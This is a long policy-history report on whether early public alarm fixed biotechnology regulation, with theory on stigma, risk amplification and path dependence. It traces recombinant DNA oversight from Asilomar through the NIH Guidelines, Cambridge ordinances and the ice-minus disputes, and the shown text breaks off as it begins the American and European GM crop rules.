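# Early public stigma, biotechnology regulation and the outlook for AI governance

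## Background: the three technologies, and how an early controversy could fix policy

Biotechnology regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and voluntary guidelines that govern how people may alter genes and use the results. It dates from the 1970s, and much of it took shape during public disputes about safety, nature and corporate power. On one reading of that history, the first disputes settled the rules for decades. If so, the present arguments over artificial intelligence may strongly affect how governments eventually regulate it. The evidence comes mainly from recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and gene drives.

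### The technologies

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg put genes from a bacterial virus into the DNA of a monkey virus. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) recounts that Berg had meant to insert the hybrid DNA into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but held back because he feared the altered bacteria might spread to people. A year later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen spliced genes, some of them from a toad, into *E. coli*. In 1975 Berg organised the Asilomar conference, which produced voluntary guidelines for the research. By 1982 US regulators had approved insulin made by bacteria altered with recombinant DNA.

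A genetically modified (GM) crop is a crop plant that carries genes inserted by recombinant DNA methods. Researchers had produced a GM tobacco plant by 1982, and Chinese farmers were growing GM tobacco commercially in 1992. The first GM food on sale was a slow-softening tomato that Calgene brought to American shops in May 1994. According to Mohorčich, the area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999 and 185 million in 2016, when the United States had 39% of the total. In the European Union, where regulators had stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, farmers could legally grow only one type of GM maize, and most of those who did were in Spain.

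A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, and so can spread through a wild population. The biologist Austin Burt proposed engineering them in 2003. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, made the idea practical about a decade later. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen site, often without adding foreign genes, and EU law calls many of its methods "new genomic techniques". In 2015, laboratories reported working CRISPR gene drives in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes. Public argument about gene drives began while they existed only in laboratories.

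### Terms for the dispute and for the rules

Stigma here means a lasting negative mark on a whole technology that makes people avoid it regardless of how risky a given product is. A framing contest is a public dispute over what kind of problem a technology poses, and therefore over who should decide about it. Toxicologists have a strong claim to judge GM maize if the question is food safety, but no special claim if the question is who controls farming. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, whose history of the anti-GM movement Mohorčich draws on, describe such a contest, in which activists rejected science and profit as the main standards and pressed for others, such as the purity of food and the consumer's right to choose.

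Product-based regulation applies when a finished product has a certain trait, while process-based regulation applies when it was made by a certain method. For example, a breeder can produce oilseed rape that survives a weedkiller by exposing seeds to a mutagen and selecting the survivors, or by inserting a gene. Product-based rules treat the two plants alike, while process-based rules send only the plant with the inserted gene to the regulator. A process-based rule resembles a stigma on a method because both cover everything the method produces, but officials may choose such a rule for reasons other than stigma.

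The United States settled its approach in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework, a White House policy that divided oversight among existing agencies. Scholars usually class it as product-based. The European Community passed two directives in 1990, one on the contained use of GM microbes and one on the release of GM organisms into the environment. Both applied because of the method used to make the organisms. In this report, a transatlantic split means a lasting difference of this kind between US and EU rules for the same technology. A moratorium is a halt to research, approvals or releases, whether set by law or only by official practice. Lock-in occurs when an early policy choice persists because it has become hard to reverse, even after the conditions that produced it have changed.

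### Three divisions that share the name polarization

Writers on technology use "polarization" for largely unrelated kinds of disagreement, one of which is between the public and experts. The magazine Undark (2018) cites a Pew Research Center study that found a wide gap between the views of American scientists and the American public on GM organisms. It also describes an older dispute over nuclear power, in which experts called the public's position "irrational" and "insane". The psychologist Paul Slovic, who recorded those words, thought the experts had failed to see how much people were weighing besides the probability of harm. Many scientists still work from what critics call the deficit model, the belief that people will agree with experts once someone explains the evidence better.

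Partisan polarization is a division of opinion or votes along party lines. Opposition that all parties share is not partisan, however fierce it is, so a technology can be heavily stigmatized without giving either party an issue to campaign on. American opinion on GM food has mostly not divided along party lines.

Policy also differs between countries, and these differences need not follow from either of the other divisions. McManigal (2013), in *Controlling Controversial Science*, compared British and American policy on GM crops and on research with human embryonic stem cells. The US was permissive on crops, while Britain, under EU law, was restrictive. On stem cells, Britain was the more permissive. In 2001 President Bush barred federal money for work on newly created cell lines. In the same year Tony Blair's government gave the research legal status and public funds, although the argument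 in Britain had divided people along much the same lines as in America. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one country is simply warier of biotechnology than the other.

### Technological stigma and the amplification of risk

The word stigma once meant a physical mark. The ancient Greeks branded people to signal that they were dangerous or immoral, which Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe as a crude form of risk management. Slovic and others extended the term to places, products and technologies. People keep using many things they know are hazardous, so stigma in this sense involves more than a belief that something is hazardous. *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a book chapter on risk-induced stigma, adds that something that was or ought to be good now seems spoiled, which makes food an obvious candidate for stigma.

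In 1989 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could cause cancer. The evidence came from animal studies at doses so large that they were acutely toxic, and no study of human populations had shown the effect. Millions of people stopped buying apples anyway. Growers claimed losses of more than $100 million, and Kunreuther and Slovic think the figure would have been higher if growers had not soon stopped using Alar. A larger scare followed in Britain, where press reports in the autumn of 1995 linked beef to a fatal brain disease. By Christmas beef consumption had fallen 20% and about 1.4 million households had stopped buying it. Whether that was an overreaction depended on how dangerous the beef was, and in 1999 Kunreuther and Slovic considered the science inconclusive. They accept that stigma can be deserved, for example by a restaurant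 with careless hygiene.

Apple growers could stop using Alar and still sell apples, just as supermarkets could drop GM ingredients and still sell biscuits. Stigma may act mainly through firms like these, which lose little by abandoning the stigmatized item and run some risk by keeping it.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) used an idea from communications theory to explain how a small event can produce a large reaction. In that theory, each transmitter strengthens some parts of a signal and weakens others before passing it on. News of a hazard goes through "stations" that do the same: the scientist who assesses it, the agency in charge, the press, campaign groups, friends and neighbours. The signal tends to grow stronger when there is a lot of information, experts disagree openly, the presentation is dramatic, or the words or images have strong associations.

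People then interpret what reaches them, and the paper uses recombinant DNA as an example. A train crash that kills many people may cause little lasting disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A minor accident in a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause a great deal, if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the risk and that worse will follow. The reaction can lead to lost sales, lawsuits, political pressure and new regulation, and people react to those in turn. It can also hurt companies not involved in the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French makers at first expected to profit, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, fell by more than a quarter. The paper also suggests that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant may have made people more worried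 about genetic engineering.

Research supports some of this. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew as they did so. George Gaskell's comparison of press coverage and opinion on GM food, summarised by Mohorčich, is consistent with the point about volume: negative attitudes in Europe rose with the amount of coverage, and European papers were not reliably more hostile than American ones. But this is a correlation, and growing public worry can also cause newspapers to print more.

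The theory has a larger gap when it is applied to decades of policy, because it explains how alarm starts and spreads much better than why a law would stay in place after the alarm had died down. Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling", left open whether it could predict which risks would be amplified, and listed the durability of stigma among the topics that still needed research. Even the short-run size of stigma was in dispute. A paper by Metz challenged the view that stigma from a nuclear waste repository would cost the surrounding region much money, and Slovic, Flynn and Gregory replied in *Stigma happens* that much of Metz's evidence rested on errors and misreadings.

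### Path dependence

Social scientists explain that step with path dependence, the idea that where a process ends up depends on the route it took. The economist Brian Arthur gave the idea a formal basis in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, agents choose between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Small accidents early on can then tip a whole economy towards one technology, which may not be the best one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to tip it back.

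An urn shows the logic. Put in one red ball and one blue ball. Draw one at random, return it together with another ball of the same colour, and repeat many times. If *r* of the *n* balls are red at some point, the expected share of red after the next draw is

(*r*/*n*) × (*r*+1)/(*n*+1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n*+1),

which simplifies to *r*/*n*. So the best forecast of the final share is always the present share. Before the first draw it is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red and one blue and the forecast jumps to 2/3, with three chances in four that red ends up in the majority. Now suppose that a hundred draws have gone by and the urn happens to hold 51 balls of each colour. Another red ball moves the forecast from 50% to 52/103, or about 50.5%, and red's chance of a final majority is only about 54%. The same event, one red ball, has over thirty times the effect on the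 forecast when it comes first.

The political scientist Paul Pierson uses this urn to argue that timing matters in politics. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), he reserves the term path dependence for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He cites Margaret Levi's requirement that, once a country has started down a track, reversing course must be very hard. Without such a restriction, the term would mean only that history matters, which nobody denies.

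Four conditions produce this kind of self-reinforcement in Arthur's account of technology, and each has a plausible counterpart in regulation:

- Set-up costs are high. A government that has built an approval system, with its committees and testing laboratories, will not lightly build another.
- People learn. Regulators get better at reading one kind of application and firms get better at writing it.
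- Coordination pays. Exporters and neighbouring countries adjust to a rule, and each adjustment makes the rule more useful to the rest.
- Expectations feed on themselves. Seed companies that expect Europe to stay closed will not develop crops for it, so few European farmers ever find out what they are missing.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the argument, replying that avoidable harmful lock-in should be rare because an investor who spots the better option can profit by backing it early. Pierson answers that politics has no such investor, since nobody can patent a better law. Politicians think in the short term, the results of a policy are hard to judge, and constitutions often deliberately make existing rules hard to change. This is a good reply, but if all law is hard to change, the survival of a strict GM rule is weak evidence about GM technology or the stigma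 on it.

Scott Page found a different problem, in the urn itself. Suppose the first three draws are red, red, blue. The chance of that is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of blue, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12, and in both cases the urn then holds three red balls and two blue. The odds of later draws therefore depend on how many balls of each color have been drawn, regardless of order. The first draw has a large effect only because it changes the odds of the draws that follow. Similarly, an early date is not enough to make a controversy important for regulation, and anyone who claims it was important has to show which later decisions it altered.

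Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, also distinguishes between history affecting what happens in each period and history affecting where the process finally settles. The first can happen without the second. For example, an early scare could shape a country's rules for fifteen years, and the country could still end up with the same rules as everybody else.

In *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), the sociologist James Mahoney sets a stricter test. The early event must be contingent, meaning that prior conditions cannot explain it, and what follows must continue almost by inertia. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), an essay on Mahoney's work, gives the American interstate highways as an example. The 1950s programme favoured cars over trains, and a viable passenger railway is now very hard to build.

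The contingency requirement is a problem for the stigma argument. If Austrians objected to GM food because of attitudes to farming and nature that they had held for generations, those attitudes explain both the alarm and the law, and the alarm did not fix the policy. Mahoney also allows for sequences in which each event is a reaction to the one before, so an early scare might lead to a strict rule, and the rule to a successful campaign against it. The early event still matters in such a sequence, but it does not lock in the policy.

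### Policy image and policy venue

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones (1991) start from nuclear power, a case in which policy did not stay locked in. They describe how Americans in the mid-1950s expected it to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as sure that it was dangerous and somehow devious. They explain the change by combining the policy image, which is the common understanding of what an issue is about, with the policy venue, which is the body with authority over it, such as an agency, a committee or a court.

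Image and venue support each other. While people see an issue as technical, they leave it to specialists, whose technical language keeps outsiders away. If the image changes, other bodies have a reason to claim the issue. They bring in new participants, who spread the new image, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Policy therefore changes little for long periods and then shifts abruptly, a pattern that *Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes to political institutions and the limited attention of decision-makers.

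European crop law may be an example. Stephan (2015), in *Overview of Regulatory Frameworks and Public Opinion*, notes that officials in Brussels framed biotechnology early on as an environmental question and placed it under the Commission's environment department. An industry or research department would have consulted different people and perhaps written a different directive. This kind of lock-in can result from an early decision about which department is responsible for a technology, even if the public isn't afraid of it at the start. It could also be reversed if the technology gained a new image and policy moved to a new venue.

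### Rival explanations

Economic interests may have decided the matter. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, whose study of the transatlantic dispute McManigal reviews, give them a large role. American producers supported GM crops, while many European farmers and retailers were sceptical. Mohorčich describes how retailers influenced their suppliers. The British supermarket chain Iceland Foods dropped GM ingredients from its own-brand goods, nearly every large European chain followed, and suppliers had to adjust. Something similar happened in America under lenient rules. Growers gave up a GM potato after restaurant and catering chains told them that they feared campaigns about their french fries. Stigma and commercial caution removed the potato without any change in the law, so someone who looked only at regulation would have missed it.

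McManigal puts more weight on institutional design. When GM foods reached the market in the mid-1990s, the US had a flexible system that had been in place for a decade and seemed to work. Protests and calls for a boycott failed there. The EU's system was decentralised and in 1998 still incomplete, which left it vulnerable to a shock. The stem cell comparison supports this reading. The Dickey Amendment, an obscure rider to the US budget for 1996, had already restricted federal money for embryo research, and Bush's 2001 decision extended it. Britain already had a 1990 law and a working regulator for embryo research, so Parliament only had to widen their scope. McManigal's account of each decision is detailed, drawing on archives and more than 40 interviews. But two technologies in two places give only four cases, and a historian who looks hard enough can find an institutional explanation for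 almost any outcome.

Another possibility is that GM food suffered from distrust caused by the beef crisis. European governments had assured people that beef was safe, people died, and soon afterwards officials were vouching for a new kind of food. Kunreuther and Slovic note that trust builds slowly and can be lost in an instant. The crisis surely made matters worse in Britain, but as a general explanation it cannot account for directives that had already passed in 1990. It also fits poorly with the 1996 Eurobarometer survey, conducted when the beef scare was well under way, in which 33% of people in Britain, where the crisis began, opposed GM food, compared with 69% in Austria.

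The simplest explanation is that shoppers had nothing to gain from GM food. Most GM crops on the market saved farmers a little money or raised yields slightly, and shoppers would notice neither change in their food. Thomas Bernauer lists weak consumer benefits among the main obstacles to GM food, together with low trust in food safety. The public has consistently been more accepting of the same methods in medicine, where the benefit is clear, and diabetics have taken insulin from altered microbes for decades. Calgene's tomato also fits this explanation. It kept longer, and shoppers bought it with a label that told them how it was made. It failed because of high costs and poorly handled shipping. Mohorčich still considers the evidence that benefits drive acceptance far from decisive.

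### What each explanation predicts

These accounts overlap, and most scholars combine several of them, but they lead to different expectations about where strict rules will appear and when they will loosen.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and farm interests | Strict rules where growers and retailers have little to gain, and looser rules when that changes | Strict rules that survive long after the main producer groups want them gone |
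| Institutional design | Approvals that continue through protests where a flexible system was already running; one country strict on one technology and lenient on another | Similar institutions with opposite results |
| Trust damaged by other scandals | Opposition that rises after a scandal, most of all where it struck, and falls as trust returns | Equal opposition before the scandal or in places it did not reach |
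| No visible consumer benefit | Acceptance of the same method in medicine, and of foods with a plain benefit | Refusal of foods that shoppers can see are better or cheaper |

The claim that stigma locks policy in is harder to establish than any of these, because three things must be true in the same case. First, the alarm must come before the rule. Whether it did depends on whose alarm one means. The European directives date from 1990, while opposition to GM food rose in nearly every EU country between the surveys of 1996 and 1999. That rise came too late to have caused the directives, but it may have helped keep them in place. Stephan argues that by the mid-1990s European officials and industry were drifting towards American-style rules, and that citizens and consumers mobilised and stopped them.

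The rule must also persist after public alarm fades. While most people still object to GM food, a government that restricts it may only be doing what voters want, and path dependence isn't needed to explain the restriction. Periods when opinion softened are more informative. If the law softened soon after, it was following opinion, but if it stayed the same for years, something other than opinion was keeping it in place.

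Finally, the rule must be difficult to reverse because of what has developed around it, such as approval bodies, trade arrangements and firms' investment decisions. The ordinary difficulty of passing a law is not enough, since that would protect a lenient rule equally well. The best evidence would be a serious attempt at repeal that failed because of the disruption it would cause. If officials relaxed a rule within a few years with little disruption, it was not locked in, even if people were very frightened when it was written.

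## Recombinant DNA: alarm, rules and relaxation, 1973 to 1986

The alarm over recombinant DNA began among the researchers themselves. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy. His *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) traces the alarm to June 1971, when Janet Mertz, one of Paul Berg's graduate students, told a workshop in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, about the plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the laboratory there, telephoned Berg to object because the virus causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

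Two years later the worry had spread from one experiment to the whole method. In June 1973 scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small specialist meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, whose eleven members published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee advised only care for work with other animal DNA. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, called for an international meeting, and admitted that it was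 acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. About 150 scientists came, mostly to settle how the research should resume. They agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and treated all their waste. Researchers would also use bacteria and carrier DNA that could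 barely survive outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier. Anyone copying primate DNA needed the third level and weakened bacteria, because primate DNA might contain hidden viruses that infect people, while frog DNA usually needed only the second level.

The participants temporarily ruled out some experiments, including work with toxin genes and with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also ruled out growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

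Berg and colleagues expected to revise these rules. They called their risk ratings "interim assignments", wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and thought that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they feared. Recombinant DNA is therefore an unusual test of lock-in, because the people who wrote the first rules designed them to be temporary.

### What the scientists left out

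The Asilomar conference was about laboratory accidents. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaign group opposed to GM crops, observed that the organisers dealt with "the means, not the ends", excluding possible abuses of the research and ethical issues such as altering human genes.

The summary statement mentions that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later, but it gives companies almost no guidance. Commercial use was already a practical concern. Stanford University had applied for a patent in 1974 on the method of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking for a pause. In 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies.

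Weapons came up again in June 1982, when NIH's advisory committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the committee decided against a ban, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered such work. But the convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, a party to it, was secretly running a large biological weapons programme.

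Leaving these matters out settled who would have authority. If the problem was the escape of bacteria, microbiologists and their funding agency were the obvious choice to deal with it. Questions about ownership or human inheritance would have called for other people, few of whom were present. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, the lawyer Harold Green recalls being one of five non-scientists the organisers invited. Some of the scientists also wanted to protect their research. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, quotes Berg's later remark that researchers feared a public debate "would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Katja Grace's case study of the conference discusses legal liability and the threat of legislation among the possible influences on it. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the scientists delayed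 their own experiments even though this set back their careers somewhat.

The narrow focus also made the rules easier to loosen, because researchers can test whether a bacterium survives in the gut, but they could not have used an experiment to answer someone who thought it wrong to mix the genes of different species.

### Federal guidelines without a federal law

NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976. The guidelines named the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4, banned the deliberate release of altered organisms, and gave local biosafety committees at universities and research institutes a role in oversight. They bound only laboratories that NIH funded, because the penalty was losing that funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they funded, and most companies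 followed them voluntarily.

Scientists guided policy in much of Europe too, and Europe and the United States had not yet split over biotechnology. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' body, as a key adviser on the guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

Congress nearly replaced these arrangements with a law. In 1977, four committees held hearings on bills that ranged from licensing laboratories to halting all the research pending a risk assessment. Two bills got through committee. Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 would have created a national commission to regulate the work, and H.R. 11192 would have extended the NIH rules to private laboratories. Neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Universities and the American Society for Microbiology had lobbied hard against strict controls,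 citing new evidence that the risks were small, and Kennedy withdrew support from the Senate bill in September 1977. A much weaker proposal in 1980, which would only have required companies to notify the government of their work, also failed.

These failures mattered later. A statute would have needed another Act of Congress to undo it, whereas NIH could change its own Guidelines.

### Cambridge takes up the question

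Soon after NIH issued the Guidelines, Cambridge, Massachusetts, began to write its own rules. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its biologists objected. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Harvard had advertised a public meeting about the building in a local paper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a newspaper story and called hearings. One protester brought a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

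Vellucci asked about sewers and why the university wanted such a laboratory in one of the country's most densely populated cities. His questions shifted the subject from research policy to public health, over which Massachusetts cities had wide powers. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of shift, in which a new image of a problem brings in a new authority.

In the summer of 1976 the Cambridge city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents. The board included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who later wrote a history of the controversy. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under conditions somewhat stricter than NIH's. The council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 research, made the NIH Guidelines compulsory in the city, and set up a biohazards committee.

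Some scientists were furious. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, complained to the provost of MIT that Cambridge forbade research that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Still, a group of mostly people without scientific training had heard both sides and had not banned the research, which counts against the fear that public involvement would severely hamper it.

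### How the rules loosened

NIH started revising the Guidelines in 1977 and published a looser version in December 1978. This included a procedure for further changes. NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director would then decide. Fourteen new members joined the committee, six of them from outside biology. Johnson's chronology shows how fast the restrictions then fell:

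- In January 1980 NIH lowered containment for some experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80% of the research. Many of them now had to notify only their local committee.
- In November 1980 it lowered containment for more kinds of host organism.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- In April 1982 it replaced the outright prohibitions with advance review of certain experiments.

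Much of the evidence concerned K-12, a strain of *E. coli* taken from a patient in the 1920s. After fifty years in laboratories, it survived poorly in the human gut. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease agreed that inserting foreign DNA was unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than in the virus itself. These results justified loosening the rules for K-12. They provided much less evidence about other bacteria, or about the risk raised in the 1974 letter that resistance genes might pass from one species to another.

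Scientists also pressed for the changes. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local biosafety committees. In April of that year Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for Susan Gottesman's alternative, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

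Business may have influenced the relaxation of the rules as much as the science did. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1980 that inventors could patent living organisms made by genetic engineering, and investors were putting money into new companies. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, treats the rules in America and Britain as the outcome of a struggle among corporations, scientists and other interests. Scheffler describes the federal relaxation as part of the deregulation of the Reagan years, but NIH revised the rules in 1978 and twice in 1980, while Jimmy Carter was president, so party politics seems to have had little to do with it. Commercial pressure and reassuring evidence grew in the same years, which makes it difficult to say how much each contributed.

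### Ice-minus and the courts

The dispute started again when researchers wanted to take altered bacteria outdoors. A common leaf bacterium, *Pseudomonas syringae*, makes a protein that helps ice to form, so plants carrying the bacterium freeze at slightly higher temperatures. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California at Berkeley, deleted the gene for the protein. They hoped that altered "ice-minus" bacteria sprayed on potato plants would crowd out the ordinary kind and reduce frost damage. NIH, which by then could grant exceptions to its ban on deliberate release, approved a small field test in June 1983.

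Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who ran the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued that September under the National Environmental Policy Act, a general 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions. In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the test and barred NIH from approving any more releases by universities. An appeals court lifted the ban on approvals in February 1985 but upheld the one on the Berkeley test, because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria would spread.

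Meanwhile the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, permission to spray its own ice-minus bacteria on strawberries in Monterey County, California. Residents objected, and the county passed a moratorium. The EPA then learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland without a permit, and suspended the permission. The company sprayed a strawberry plot elsewhere in California in April 1987, and the Berkeley team planted its potatoes a few days later, nearly four years after NIH had approved the test. Vandals damaged both plots. No company ever sold the altered bacteria, although growers could later buy a naturally occurring bacterium for the same purpose.

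The Guidelines were quite permissive by then and had little to do with the delay. Rifkin used a law unrelated to genetics, and Monterey County used its ordinary powers over land. A field test gave judges, a pesticide regulator and neighbours a reason to intervene that a sealed laboratory had not. The test was still stalled when the White House issued its Coordinated Framework in June 1986.

### Responsible scientists, or a closed door

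Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone else, stopped work, agreed on precautions and relaxed them as the evidence came in. No epidemic followed, and patients got recombinant insulin. But the absence of an accident doesn't show whether the precautions prevented one or the hazard never existed.

The critics mostly object to who had the authority to decide. The Cambridge board, whose members included Krimsky, said that decisions about risks and benefits should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Wright, quoted by Scheffler, called Congress's failure to regulate private research a "non-decision". In the critics' view, the scientists won by defining the issue as laboratory safety, and loosened the rules once outsiders had lost interest.

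In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the Asilomar conference's real legacy was a model of self-government by scientists. In an extract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Hurlbut concedes that the model may protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but blames it for "reactive distrust" in the long run. If so, Asilomar was partly responsible for later fights over biotechnology. This is plausible but hard to prove, because people who distrusted GM food in the 1990s had more recent reasons to do so. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to using a mythic "Asilomar-in-memory" as a guide to gene editing.

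The fiftieth anniversary reopened the argument. In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy gathered about 300 people from six continents at Asilomar for four days, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Endy told Michigan Public (2025) that the organisers had deliberately recruited younger participants, and one person interviewed for the same report had come to think that researchers should not be the only ones with a say. Critics disputed the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose, in an open statement published while it was under way and reported in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The participants went on to produce 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, which Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy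 of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public.

### What lasted

Alarm led to strict containment rules, as the stigma argument requires, but NIH soon relaxed them. It exempted the most widely used system five years after issuing the rules, and the outright prohibitions lasted less than six years. Laboratories changed their practices without much disruption.

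The local committees and the link to funding survived much longer, partly because keeping them was convenient. Universities already had staff and procedures in place, and NIH could change what the committees reviewed without abolishing them. It also helped that the system could take on new subjects. NIH (2019) streamlined its oversight of human gene transfer and focused the Guidelines on biosafety, and NIH (2024) added requirements for laboratory work with gene drives.

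Local law in Massachusetts comes closer to lock-in. In 1978 the Cambridge council accidentally repealed its ordinance, and the mistake was discovered only in 1980, when a company called Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen helped the city write a new ordinance, which the council passed in 1981 by eight votes to one. Scheffler explains that the company wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and preferred strict rules it could plan around to having none. Neighbouring Somerville had no ordinance, and when another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried to open there in 1981, about 200 residents turned up to question it and the city would not grant a permit.

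Lenders and landlords later asked biotechnology firms for proof of local approval, and an industry association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA. Each adoption made the next more useful to investors, which is the kind of self-reinforcement Pierson describes. But the rules spread because companies found them valuable, and companies that wanted to keep the rules were not trapped by them. No one seriously tried to repeal the rules, so it is unclear how hard they were to remove.

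Public unease also outlasted the federal restrictions. When someone accidentally set off a fire alarm at Biogen, the Cambridge fire department would not enter the building because it feared what was inside. Companies worried that such fears could return at any time, and they valued a local permit partly because it gave them an answer to those fears.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines. Under the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), every institution that receives NIH money would still need a local biosafety committee with at least two outside members, and could still lose funding for breaking the rules. An accompanying comparison (NIH 2026) shows larger changes in what the committees would review. A single member could approve some low-risk experiments, and committees would no longer have to review GM plants. They would have to review naturally occurring agents that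 cause human disease, whether or not anyone had altered their genes. NIH took comments until 19 October, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the old Guidelines as current in September. No final replacement had appeared by early December.

The draft would also count changes made with chemicals or radiation as genetic modification. NIH's biosafety oversight would then no longer be limited to work that involves joining DNA, which had triggered these rules since 1976.

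## GM crops: how American and European rules parted, 1986 to 2004

In June 1986 the White House published its Coordinated Framework for biotechnology regulation, and in the same month a Danish law written specifically for genetic engineering took effect. In 2004 American farmers were growing GM crops on tens of millions of hectares, while the EU was just resuming approvals after a halt of about five years.

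| Year | United States | European Community, later EU |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The White House divides oversight among existing agencies (June) | The Commission announces that it will propose special laws (November) |
| 1990 | Regulators clear a cheese-making enzyme from altered microbes (March) | Governments adopt Directives 90/219 and 90/220 (April) |
| 1992 | The Food and Drug Administration decides to treat GM foods like other foods (May) | The Commission proposes a law on novel foods |
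| 1996–97 | Farmers begin planting GM soybeans and maize on a large scale | American GM soybeans arrive; three countries ban a GM maize that the Commission has approved |
| 1999 | A laboratory study suggests that GM maize pollen can kill monarch butterflies (May) | Environment ministers declare a halt to approvals (June) |
| 2000 | Campaigners find StarLink maize, approved only for animals, in taco shells (September) | The EU backs precaution in a treaty on trade in GM organisms (January) |
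| 2001 | Regulators propose compulsory notice of new GM foods but never adopt the rule | Directive 2001/18 replaces Directive 90/220 |
| 2003–04 | The government challenges the European halt at the World Trade Organization | New laws require labelling and tracing; the Commission resumes approvals (May 2004) |

### American rules: old laws for new organisms

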